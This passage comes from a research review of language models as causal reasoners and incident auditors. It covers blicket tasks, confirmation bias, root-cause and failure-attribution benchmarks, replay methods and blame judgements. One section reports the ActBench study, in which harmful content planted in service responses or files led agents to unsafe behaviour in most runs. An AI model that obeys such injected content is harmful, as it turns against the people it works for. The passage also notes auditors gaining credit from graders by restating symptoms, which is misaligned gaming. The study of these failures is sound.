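2. Ordinary code deletes every hypothesis that contradicts something the model has already observed.
3. The model chooses a move that would disprove some of those that remain, and the cycle repeats.

In the reported comparison of exploration, GPT-4o did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule when it started with enough hypotheses. But the method gives the model more help than a list of hypotheses. Code checks the hypotheses, and the instructions restrict them to rules that need either one blicket or all of them, which tells the model that AND rules are possible.

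That hint may matter a lot. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start that the rule could be of either kind, and it solved every standard game under both kinds of rule. But Sonnet 4.5 is much newer than GPT-4o, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the hint.

### When the rule changes or the machine is unreliable

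Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI made the game harder by changing the rule partway through without telling the model. For example, objects A and B together might light the machine three times, after which only C would. Sonnet 4.5 got 87 per cent of 110 such games right. Many of its mistakes came from stopping too soon. In 12 games it answered just as the rule changed, before seeing any sign of it. When it carried on long enough to see the machine behave differently, it was right 98 per cent of the time.

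The researchers then chose a new rule that needed three objects together. In games where the model saw some evidence of the change, its accuracy was 80 per cent, and this rose to 100 per cent with a scaffold. The scaffold was a program that led the model through four stages (single objects, combinations, review and verification) and prompted it to look for a changed rule when its old one stopped working. In a larger follow-up, they attributed 94 per cent of the gain in accuracy to the fixed stages. The prompts mainly stopped the model from answering too early. Alderete and colleagues refined the game and the scaffold over a series of runs, and they adopted their main measure only after noticing the early answers, so the size of the scaffold's advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

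The scaffold did not help with a machine that responded to the right pair of objects only 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy was between 73 and 77 per cent with or without it. This is the more worrying result for incident work, because intermittent faults are common and one day without trouble after a change doesn't show that the change was harmless.

### Adults and models choosing their own tests

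People may prefer OR rules partly because experimenters have usually chosen the evidence they see. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 306 adults and a four-object version of the machine. A third chose their own tests. Another third each watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. The remaining third proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests.

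Under the AND rule, 69 per cent of people who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched. Both groups had the same evidence, so the difference must lie in how they used it. People who choose a test usually have a question in mind that the result will answer. Only 12 per cent of people who proposed tests but saw unrelated results were right. That figure may reflect confusion more than learning, because people expecting the result of their own test may be badly misled by the result of another.

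Six language models also played, choosing their own tests. The table shows how often each player got both the objects and the rule right.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
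| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every model did worse under the AND rule, and so did the adults. GPT-5 did only slightly worse, and it outperformed the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models fell short of the best people under the AND rule, but they chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. They also write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but the experiment gives little support for this because no model took part in the two passive conditions. The 24 games were six arrangements of the objects, each played four times at temperature zero, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate trials would.

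Samiei and colleagues attribute the difficulty of AND rules to ambiguity. If A and B together light the machine, the cause could be A, B or the pair, whereas if A lights it alone, A must be a cause. This ambiguity arises when a player starts with an empty machine and adds objects. If the player instead starts with every object on the machine and removes them one at a time, the light goes out under the AND rule whenever a blicket is removed, so each removal shows whether one object is a blicket. Removing objects under the AND rule is therefore as informative as adding them under the OR rule, which is consistent with the similar number of moves that GX-Chen and colleagues' program needed for each rule. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from the habit of testing each object by itself, which works well only if causes act alone.

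### Looking for evidence against a guess

People who favour a hypothesis may choose tests that are likely to agree with it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and the classic demonstration is Peter Wason's number game from 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to work out the rule. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. More triples of this kind would also fit, because the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the error, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Only six people got the rule right with their first announcement. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 among the others.

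*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on the game. Three of them played both with and without written reasoning, for a total of eleven set-ups. Each of the 80 games began with a triple that fitted four plausible rules, including the hidden one. The model then had up to 45 rounds in which to state a guess, test a triple and learn whether it fitted the hidden rule.

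All eleven set-ups proposed more triples that agreed with their guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to agreeing triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Set-ups that tried more contradicting triples tended to find the rule more often, but reasoning improved success without reducing the bias towards agreeing triples. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 41 per cent of games instead of 33, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

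Testing a triple that fits the guess can be useful, because if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, the triple can fail and so disprove the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend their ratio by arguing that their hidden rules were generally broad. The ratio would be a poor guide to the quality of an investigation that began with too broad a suspicion, such as "something in last night's release".

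They tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to take one property of its last triple and propose a triple that is opposite in that respect. The other instruction, called dual-goal, asks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Averaging the reported success rates gives the following:

| | Original instructions | Think in opposites | Dual-goal |
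|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

So the improvement from 42 to 56 per cent, which the paper's abstract gives as an overall average, is the result for reasoning models. In other models, thinking in opposites helped a little and the dual-goal instruction made results slightly worse.

After fine-tuning, or further training on examples, the models kept the better habits without the instruction. Qwen3-8B's success rate almost tripled after Jhaveri and colleagues trained it on tests that a larger model had chosen while thinking in opposites. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on tests that each had chosen this way itself, both also improved at the blicket task, which was not in the training, though less than when they received the instruction directly. Qwen3-8B also got better at correcting its own mathematics,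 solving 60 per cent of problems from a 2025 competition within six attempts, up from 33 per cent before the training. Qwen3-32B's gain in mathematics was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the blicket task, telling models to think in opposites raised the average success of models with reasoning from 52 to 62 per cent but made no difference for those without it. The instruction takes almost no effort to try on an auditor model, though nobody in these studies tested it on an incident.

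### Using a causal structure and finding one

These results seem to conflict with Dettki and colleagues' finding that most models explain away more than people do and rarely link independent causes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given both kinds of test, did well on colliders. But GPT-4o misread complete evidence about AND machines and found only 11 per cent of the hidden number rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about a quarter of those rules.

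A collider prompt states the causal structure, so the model only has to work out what follows from it. In the blicket task, the model must first determine which objects are causes and how they combine, by choosing tests that can distinguish the possibilities and keeping track of which ones remain. A mistake at any of these steps gives the model the wrong structure, and it will then reach a wrong answer even if its reasoning from that structure is sound.

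The collider tests could not have revealed a preference for OR rules, because their later prompts described causes that act independently, as under an OR rule. A model that assumed every pair of causes worked this way would have answered well. It would go wrong only on a problem where the causes had to act together, as they do in some incidents.

The gap between the two abilities is smaller in newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, made few or no mistakes on ordinary AND and OR machines, so newer models may no longer prefer OR rules on such small puzzles. The evidence for an illusion of causality comes only from models that were released in 2024 and had no chance to write out their reasoning. The difficulty with unreliable machines is better evidence of a current weakness, because it appeared in a model that had mastered the standard game.

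Real records are also less orderly than any of these games, in which the player could see every object and the light was always accurate. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AI agents with games that include hidden common causes, measurement errors and misleadingly selected cases. An auditor model faces all three in an archive of incidents, and often has only what other people chose to log. That puts it in the position of Samiei and colleagues' observers, who identified the right objects less often than the people they watched, despite having the same evidence.

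## Tests of models as investigators of failures

Researchers have also tested whether models can find the cause of a failure from records of it. In root cause analysis, a model receives alerts or reports from a broken service and looks for the original fault. In failure attribution, it reads the transcript of an AI system that failed at a task and names the agent and the step that caused the failure. Models from 2026 are much better at failure attribution than those of a year earlier, but on long transcripts they still miss the step labelled as the cause more often than they find it. Some of those misses may not be mistakes, because a failure can have more than one defensible cause.

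### Faults in cloud software

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models on 300 cases from two demonstration services. Engineers had introduced the faults on purpose, so the right answers were known. The tests covered many conditions and totaled 48,000 runs.

The task was easier than a real investigation because ordinary statistical software had already picked out the abnormal measurements, error messages and slow calls between services. The model received only these alerts and a map of how the components depend on each other. It proposed three explanations in order of likelihood, each naming a component, a type of fault and the path by which it had spread.

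Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the most accurate explanations overall. These are its results when it received all the information at once:

| | First guess right | By chance | One of three guesses right | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS: component | 36% | 10% | 52% | 30% |
| MicroSS: type of fault | 42% | 20% | 51% | 60% |
| MicroSS: both | 31% | 2% | 36% | 6% |
| Online Boutique: component | 7% | 2% | 22% | 5% |
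| Online Boutique: type of fault | 8% | 7% | 24% | 20% |
| Online Boutique: both | 1.9% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.4% |

On MicroSS, the smaller service, the model did far better than chance but still got more than two thirds of its first guesses wrong. On Online Boutique, which has 60 components instead of 24 and 15 types of fault instead of five, only about one first guess in fifty was fully right. The one score below chance is less bad than it looks, because the chance figure of 60 per cent assumes that the three guesses each name a different type of fault, which puts a model that suspects the same type in three places at a disadvantage.

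The models did not generally name the fault more accurately when they could investigate by looking up components and connections. On MicroSS, the smallest model, Llama 3.2, had the right component among its three guesses 31 per cent of the time when it received all the information at once. This fell to 23 per cent when it looked up information step by step, and to 5 per cent when it also had to plan the investigation in advance. About three quarters of its planned runs ended in an execution error.

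Looking things up helped some larger models trace how a fault could have spread. On MicroSS, the share of cases in which Llama 3.3 proposed at least one path that existed on the map rose from 61 to 73 per cent. However, it named the right component and fault type less often than Qwen 3 32B did. A path on the map shows only how a fault could have spread, and a wrong explanation that includes one may look more convincing to a reviewer.

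The models were usually more accurate when Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts about calls between services, which were numerous and noisy. Accuracy for the component and fault type together rose by up to about 7 percentage points. The models also tended to focus on which service had called which and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. A shared machine is a common cause, so an investigator who overlooks it may conclude that one of its effects caused the other.

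### The errors in their reasoning

Riddell and colleagues read samples of the models' reasoning and sorted the errors they found into sixteen types:

- **General reasoning:** inventing evidence, getting the order of events wrong, claiming causal links that nothing supports, relying on weak evidence, settling on one hypothesis too early, using invalid arguments, and contradicting earlier statements.
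- **Diagnosing software:** misreading a measurement, blaming the component that shows the symptom, blaming one copy of a service when the evidence doesn't single it out, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
- **Running the investigation:** keeping a claim after contrary evidence, treating imagined results as real, speculating at length, repeating earlier work, and miscalculating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then looked for these errors in 3,073 of the runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its judgements and reported a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

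Four of the sixteen types resemble the errors from laboratory studies, or would matter most to someone assigning a cause:

| Error | Nearest laboratory finding | Association with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious causal attribution: claiming a link that neither the alerts nor the map supports | Illusion of causality, Markov violations | Not among the strongest predictors |
| Confused provenance: blaming the component that shows the symptom | None directly; it mistakes an effect for a cause | Went with right answers, because of how the researchers counted |
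| Anchoring: settling on one hypothesis too early | Confirmation bias in the number game | Accuracy at least 15 points lower |
| Failure to update: keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts | Weak explaining away, loosely | Accuracy at least 15 points lower |

Runs that showed anchoring were at least 45 per cent less likely to reach a right answer, as were runs that showed failure to update. Repeating earlier work and choosing evidence arbitrarily had associations of similar size. The odd result for confused provenance arose because each run produced three explanations. The researchers counted a run as correct if any of the three was right, and as confused if any was confused. A run could therefore count as both if the model named the right fault first, then added a poor third guess because the task required one.

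These associations do not show how much accuracy would improve if a model stopped anchoring, because a confusing incident could make a model stick with its first explanation and also make the fault hard to find.

Every case had exactly one fault, which further limits the comparison with the laboratory. An investigator who identified that fault could safely dismiss every other possible cause, so treating causes as mutually exclusive did no harm. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would explain away by the right amount when two faults might both be present.

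### Reports that do not contain the answer

For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 reports that engineers at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian had published after real failures. They removed any sentences that gave away the cause, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 summarise the rest, and asked eight models to name the cause.

Researchers checked 375 answers by hand, 125 from each of three models. Only 99 of them, or 26.4 per cent, gave the right cause, and only seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely. GPT-4.1 got 34 right, and the two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, got 32 and 33.

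In one case from July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. A configuration change in a load balancer caused the failure. The model's answer was a fault in the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored well on automatic measures that compare its wording with the engineers' explanation. Tran and colleagues note that such explanations often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom. The summary already contains A, so a model can match much of the right answer's wording by repeating A, without identifying B. An organisation that graded an auditor model by how closely its verdicts resembled old incident reports would reward it for restating symptoms.

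A description of failed uploads does not show whether a load balancer or a database caused the failure. For many of these summaries, the best answer may have been a list of possible causes and a request for more evidence. The three models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. The low score therefore partly reflects how little the summaries contained. It is more worrying for oversight that the models usually named a cause anyway, although a task that asks for a cause may discourage caution.

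### Naming the decisive step

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, the transcript usually contains several mistakes, many of which made no difference to the outcome. *DCFA* (2026) describes the usual target of an investigation as the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. Suppose one agent misreads the date of a conference, a second therefore books a hotel for the wrong week, and a third misspells the hotel's name in its summary. The misread date is the decisive error. The spelling mistake is easy to see, but correcting it would not have fixed the booking.

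This definition is counterfactual, like the earlier question of whether undoing a configuration change would have prevented the outage. The investigator must therefore find an error in the transcript and judge how the rest of the run would have gone without it.

The standard test of this ability is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. *AgenTracer*, published at a 2026 conference, reported that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10 per cent accurate.

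Later models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported these results for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| | Short: agent | Short: step | Long: agent | Long: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
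| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |

The exact percentages fit test sets of only 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long transcripts is a single transcript. Comparisons with the 2025 results are also rough, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested only part of the benchmark. Still, the improvement in naming the step is too large for these differences to explain easily.

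Opus 5 named the right agent but the wrong step in 46 per cent of the long transcripts. An engineer who acted on such an answer would look in the right part of the system but might fix the wrong thing.

### What models encode and what they answer

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models hold information about the decisive step that they fail to report. They studied seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the faulty step from the numbers the model computes internally as it reads.

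The probes usually did much better than the models' own answers. With the best of three prompting methods, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in 14 per cent of short transcripts and 7 per cent of long ones. Its probe found the right step in 48 per cent of the short transcripts and 29 per cent of the long ones.

The researchers then tried to make the models use this information. They identified the parts of each model that attended most to the faulty step, and the parts that most influenced its answer. As the model answered, they adjusted the second set to favour the step that the first set attended to most. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 14 to 30 per cent on short transcripts, but only from 7 to 11 per cent on long ones.

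Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, which may overstate what the models know. The probe learned from transcripts with the answers marked, while the model had no such training, so the probe could have learned what marked steps tend to look like without representing why the run failed.

Xu and Gao (2026) report a result in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that fits this suspicion. They trained a probe on the internal activity of another small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on a different benchmark. The probe found 78 per cent of the errors that researchers had inserted into runs but only 31 per cent of those that agents had made themselves. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the benchmark, found 55 per cent of the agents' own errors.

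### Errors inserted on purpose

Human labels are expensive and open to dispute, so some researchers now create failures with a known cause. Jiale Liu and colleagues built *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, from runs that had succeeded. They replayed each run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error. The labels rest on a comparison between two runs, which is better evidence than an annotator's opinion.

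Inserting an error can also leave traces that reveal it. Xu and Gao examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent called ALFAgent played a text game about household tasks. They built a classifier that judged each step using only the words in that step, and it found the inserted error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's o3 read the whole transcript and found the error in between 56 and 59 per cent of runs. The classifier also found the error in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs of another agent.

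In all but one of the ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, which gave a second clue to the error's location. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9 points or less, so they had not been relying on this clue. An organisation that trained its own auditor model on such data could get excellent test scores from a model that fails on real incidents.

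The word classifier may also have succeeded because the inserted text states the mistake so plainly that a careful reader would notice it without seeing any other step. Xu and Gao could not separate this effect from the effect of traces left by the insertion.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones, and the two kinds give opposite rankings:

| | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural errors | All 163 |
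|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the current turn | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The overall scores are equal only because of the benchmark's particular mix of natural and inserted errors. The scores on natural errors are the better guide for auditing real incidents, even though there are fewer such errors. Part of the difference between the two types may come from subject matter, because all the coding failures had inserted errors.

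The scoring rule can also hide poor performance. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on a benchmark that asks which agents were at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent, and blaming every agent scored 49 per cent. When the answer had to name exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 scored 21 per cent, and blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent.

Sometimes a step's position is enough to identify it as the decisive step in a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), as cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), reports that always naming the last step was right between 67 and 96 per cent of the time on existing benchmarks. Accuracy fell to near chance on failures whose decisive step the researchers could confirm by replaying the run. Canale and Soulis built the ReplayRCA benchmark partly to keep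 a step's position from revealing the answer.

### Several defensible answers

Even a label given in good faith may be only one of several good answers. Suppose one agent uses the wrong exchange rate and a second agent, assigned to check the figures, approves the result. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. The rule of naming the earliest mistake selects the exchange rate, but someone redesigning the system might reasonably call the missed check the decisive failure.

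The definition is harder to apply in the opposite case, where either of two mistakes would have ruined the task on its own. Correcting only one still leaves the task failed, so no single step counts as decisive. The same problem arose in the outage with both faults present.

In some failures, the agent takes no harmful action but never does something it should have done. Naagarajan and Streif label these failures at the point where the agent gave up. This convention is sensible, but an engineer can't tell from the label when the agent should have acted.

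In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.93) on the broader question of why AI agents had failed at software tasks, including whether the agent or a defect in the task was to blame. Agreement with people reached 0.83 for the best model, GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code and tests while investigating. Weaker models too often blamed the task and gave plausible defences of the agent.

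The scores for naming a step are therefore low partly because some answers marked wrong are ones a reasonable person might accept, though none of these studies shows how many. This problem affects the scores for naming an agent less when the defensible steps all belong to one agent, but that advantage is lost when they are divided between two, as with the exchange rate and the missed check.

### Causes and things that accompany failure

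Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads finished transcripts cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main example comes from ActBench, a collection of tests in which harmful content reaches an AI agent through a channel such as a response from an online service or a file on the computer. In 84.9 per cent of the 9,199 runs that ended in unsafe behaviour, the agent had received the harmful content through a service response. But the share was almost the same among the tasks themselves, since 225 of the 266 that they could classify, or 84.6 per cent, delivered the content that way. Someone who read only the unsafe runs would not see this and might conclude that service responses are especially dangerous.

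The useful comparison is between the channels' failure rates. Service responses led to unsafe behaviour in 7,810 of 13,500 attacks (58 per cent), and local sources did so in 1,389 of 2,460 (56 per cent). After adjustment for the kind of attack and the behaviour involved, the odds of an unsafe run were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local sources. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show which channel, if either, was riskier. Failing to compare the rates is the same mistake as ignoring the untreated patients in the test for illusions of causality.

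Pakhomov and Nijkamp find similar problems in published lists of reasons why agents fail. One list, drawn from 150 runs, included failures to verify results. But its creators noted that these were also common in successful runs, which a reader who sees only failed runs could not notice.

The objection applies most strongly to claims about how an agent's history affected its behaviour. If a transcript shows an agent paying a 200-euro refund when the policy allowed 20, a reader can be confident about why the final accounts are wrong, because the payment changes them mechanically. It is harder to know whether the agent overpaid because of a misleading message twenty steps earlier. That depends on what the agent would have done without the message, which the transcript doesn't record.

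Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept reading as evidence if researchers have first tested the method against a representative set of replayed failures. This matters because no organisation is likely to replay every incident.

### Replaying a failure with one change

An executed counterfactual answers the question by running the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposal and *ReplayRCA* differ in detail, but together they suggest this procedure:

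1. Restore everything to the moment before the suspected step, including files, databases, the agent's conversation and the state of any random processes.
2. Let the run continue without changes and compare it with the original, to check that the restoration worked.
3. Restore that moment again and change one thing, such as the agent's next action or a message in its history.
4. Let the same agent continue several times, because its choices are partly random.
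5. Run the same number of continuations with nothing changed, as a placebo.
6. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the change.

The placebo prevents a model from getting credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Canale and Soulis chose failures that seldom corrected themselves, yet when they restarted runs at a random step without changing the agent's action, 28 per cent of the continuations succeeded.

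Canale and Soulis used this procedure to score 13 models as investigators. The failures came from small AI agents that did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and recording damaged stock. Failed runs averaged 66 steps. Each investigator read a failed run and proposed a replacement for the action at one step, but could not leave the agent any advice. The researchers then continued the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action.

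In one run, an agent handled a customer's complaint about late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Nine investigators rewrote the email at step 43, and for each of them four or five of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised successes from none to three. Correcting either step could therefore make the run succeed, though an annotator would have had to choose one. Another investigator made the outcome worse by changing a refund at step 42. All five continuations failed with the change, while three of five succeeded without it.

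Across 62 failures, the best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it by 43 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 36, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On five of the failures, no model succeeded.

Scoring models by their agreement with a label would have ranked them differently. When Canale and Soulis treated the step that most other models chose as the right answer, GPT-6 Astra came first, though it was eighth at repairing runs. A model's ability to name the step that others would name is only loosely related to whether it knows how to fix the problem.

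A model can also give different diagnoses of the same failure. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, examined all 62 failures twice with the same instructions and chose the same step only 74 per cent of the time. Its average score barely changed, but an organisation investigating one serious incident needs a reliable diagnosis of that incident. Asking the model several times would at least reveal the disagreement.

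Canale and Soulis also had models supervise the runs as they happened. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one of them, but did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 31 points as a supervisor, compared with 45 when it investigated the same runs afterwards. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Three other models showed no reliable difference between the two tasks. A model's success at investigating failures is therefore weak evidence that it can prevent them.

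### Limits of replay

A restored copy of a test environment may behave differently from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The saved data were identical, and the five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved data had left out the current position in a sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

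Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. The problem's practical importance is uncertain because the task's final result never changed. The experiment used a fixed program that kept retrying failed tools, and a language model might react differently.

Failures are harder still to investigate when a model runs on a company's servers, because its runs may not be exactly reproducible. In a small check, Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of four comparisons gave the same output. Investigators then have to compare success rates over multiple continuations. Five are enough to show a large effect, but a change in one outcome moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

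A successful repair may not identify the original cause. Restarting a server can end an outage that began with a memory leak, but people wouldn't call the lack of a restart its cause. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an intervention that works, even if it doesn't target the earliest cause. Testing one correction at a time can also miss causes. If two independent mistakes would each have ruined the task, correcting only one would still leave a failure, so neither would appear to matter unless the investigators corrected both together.

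Editing the history creates another problem when the original mistake changed the agent's environment. For example, an agent might delete a file because of a false message. If investigators remove the message but leave the file deleted, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen without the message. To measure the message's full effect, they have to restart the agent from a point before the message arrived.

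These methods work best in environments built for them. The simulated shop stores its entire state as data, which Canale and Soulis can restore exactly. A real incident may involve customers, other companies and emails that nobody can unsend. Some failures were also inconsistent, like the unreliable blicket machine, and often disappeared on a second attempt. Canale and Soulis left these out of their test because the effect of a repair on them is hard to measure.

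### Links to the laboratory errors

These tests give a wrong verdict a zero whatever caused it, so the score does not show which of the errors seen in laboratory studies, if any, the model made. If an auditor model blames a planning agent for a failure that a search agent caused, it may have linked two unrelated events, kept suspecting the planner after finding the search agent's mistake, or assumed that the transcript mentioned every possible cause. It may instead have lost track of a long transcript or followed a misleading cue in the wording.

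The failure categories from root cause analysis come closer, but they describe what a model wrote, not why. A model that keeps a claim after new evidence contradicts it may have given that evidence too little weight or overlooked it.

In a more direct test, researchers would put two independent faults into a service they can replay. They would ask the model how likely one fault was, tell it that the other was present, and ask again. The change in its answer would measure explaining away, and reruns with each fault removed would show how much each had contributed to the failure. In the benchmarks described here, models name a cause, agent or step instead of giving a probability, so these benchmarks cannot measure explaining away or Markov violations.

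## Tests of how models assign responsibility and blame

Finding the step that caused a failure does not settle who is responsible for it or how much blame they deserve. Suppose an engineer makes a configuration change that brings a service down. If a manager ordered the change and was supposed to check it first, the manager may be more responsible for the outage than the engineer. If the engineer was careless but had been awake for thirty hours on the company's orders, colleagues may hold the engineer responsible without blaming them much.

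*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines responsibility as how accountable a person is for an event, and blame as whether the person deserves moral criticism after excuses and justifications are considered. On this view, a person is responsible for an event only if they helped cause it, and deserves blame only if they are responsible for it. But a person can cause harm without being responsible for it, or be responsible without deserving blame.

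### From cause to blame

Psychologists have proposed several models of how people move from judging cause to judging responsibility and blame. In Bernard Weiner's model, an observer first asks whether the person or the situation caused the outcome, then whether the person could have controlled it, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances. In Kelly Shaver's model, once the observer has decided that a human action caused a harm, blame depends on whether the person foresaw the harm, intended it and acted freely, and whether they have a justification or an excuse.

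In Bertram Malle and colleagues' model of blame, an observer first judges whether a person caused the outcome, then whether they acted intentionally. If they did, the observer considers their reasons. If not, the observer asks whether the person had a duty to prevent the outcome and was able to.

All three models start with a judgement about cause, so a mistake in that judgement can make the verdict wrong even if every later step is sound. For example, an auditor model might wrongly trace an outage to the configuration change when an expired certificate caused it. The auditor would then check whether the engineer knew the risk and could have avoided it. Even if it answered both questions correctly, it could still blame the engineer, and it would not check whose job it was to renew the certificate.

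Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal definition in which an agent's responsibility can depend on the other causes. Responsibility is 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the agent's action to be decisive. If two faults occur and either alone would have brought down a service, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because neither is decisive unless the other is absent. An investigator who overlooks one fault will give the other full responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) drew on this idea to study how people judge several agents who produce an outcome together.

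### Agreement with human judgements

Yu and colleagues used stories to test how 32 language models assign responsibility and blame. Some were based on earlier psychological research. In one, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader does and orders a strike on it anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows. Other stories were rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict.

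For each person, the model had to choose a level of responsibility (none, low, medium or high) and, separately, a level of blame. Two experts in social psychology answered the same questions, in Chinese and in English. The experts agreed on 87 per cent of the questions, and the researchers kept only those 7,639.

xAI's Grok-4.3 came closest to the experts, choosing the same level 58 per cent of the time on average. The models had an easier set of questions than the experts, because the researchers had dropped every question on which the experts disagreed. Most models matched the exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, but were better at ranking the people in a story by blame. They could often tell who deserved more blame without agreeing on how much.

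The researchers also trained linear probes, like those in the failure-attribution research, to detect five features of the theories from the internal activity of five small open-weight models. The features were whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could prevent it and had a duty to prevent it. For deliberate action and duty, the probes' accuracy approached 90 per cent in three of the models, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

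They then altered the models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken one feature at a time, and checked whether each model's judgement rose or fell as the theories predict. They tested five features and two kinds of judgement in five models. Changes made 60 per cent of the way through the models' layers passed the test in 33 of the 50 combinations. Deliberate action and duty passed in every model for both judgements, while the ability to prevent the outcome passed least often.

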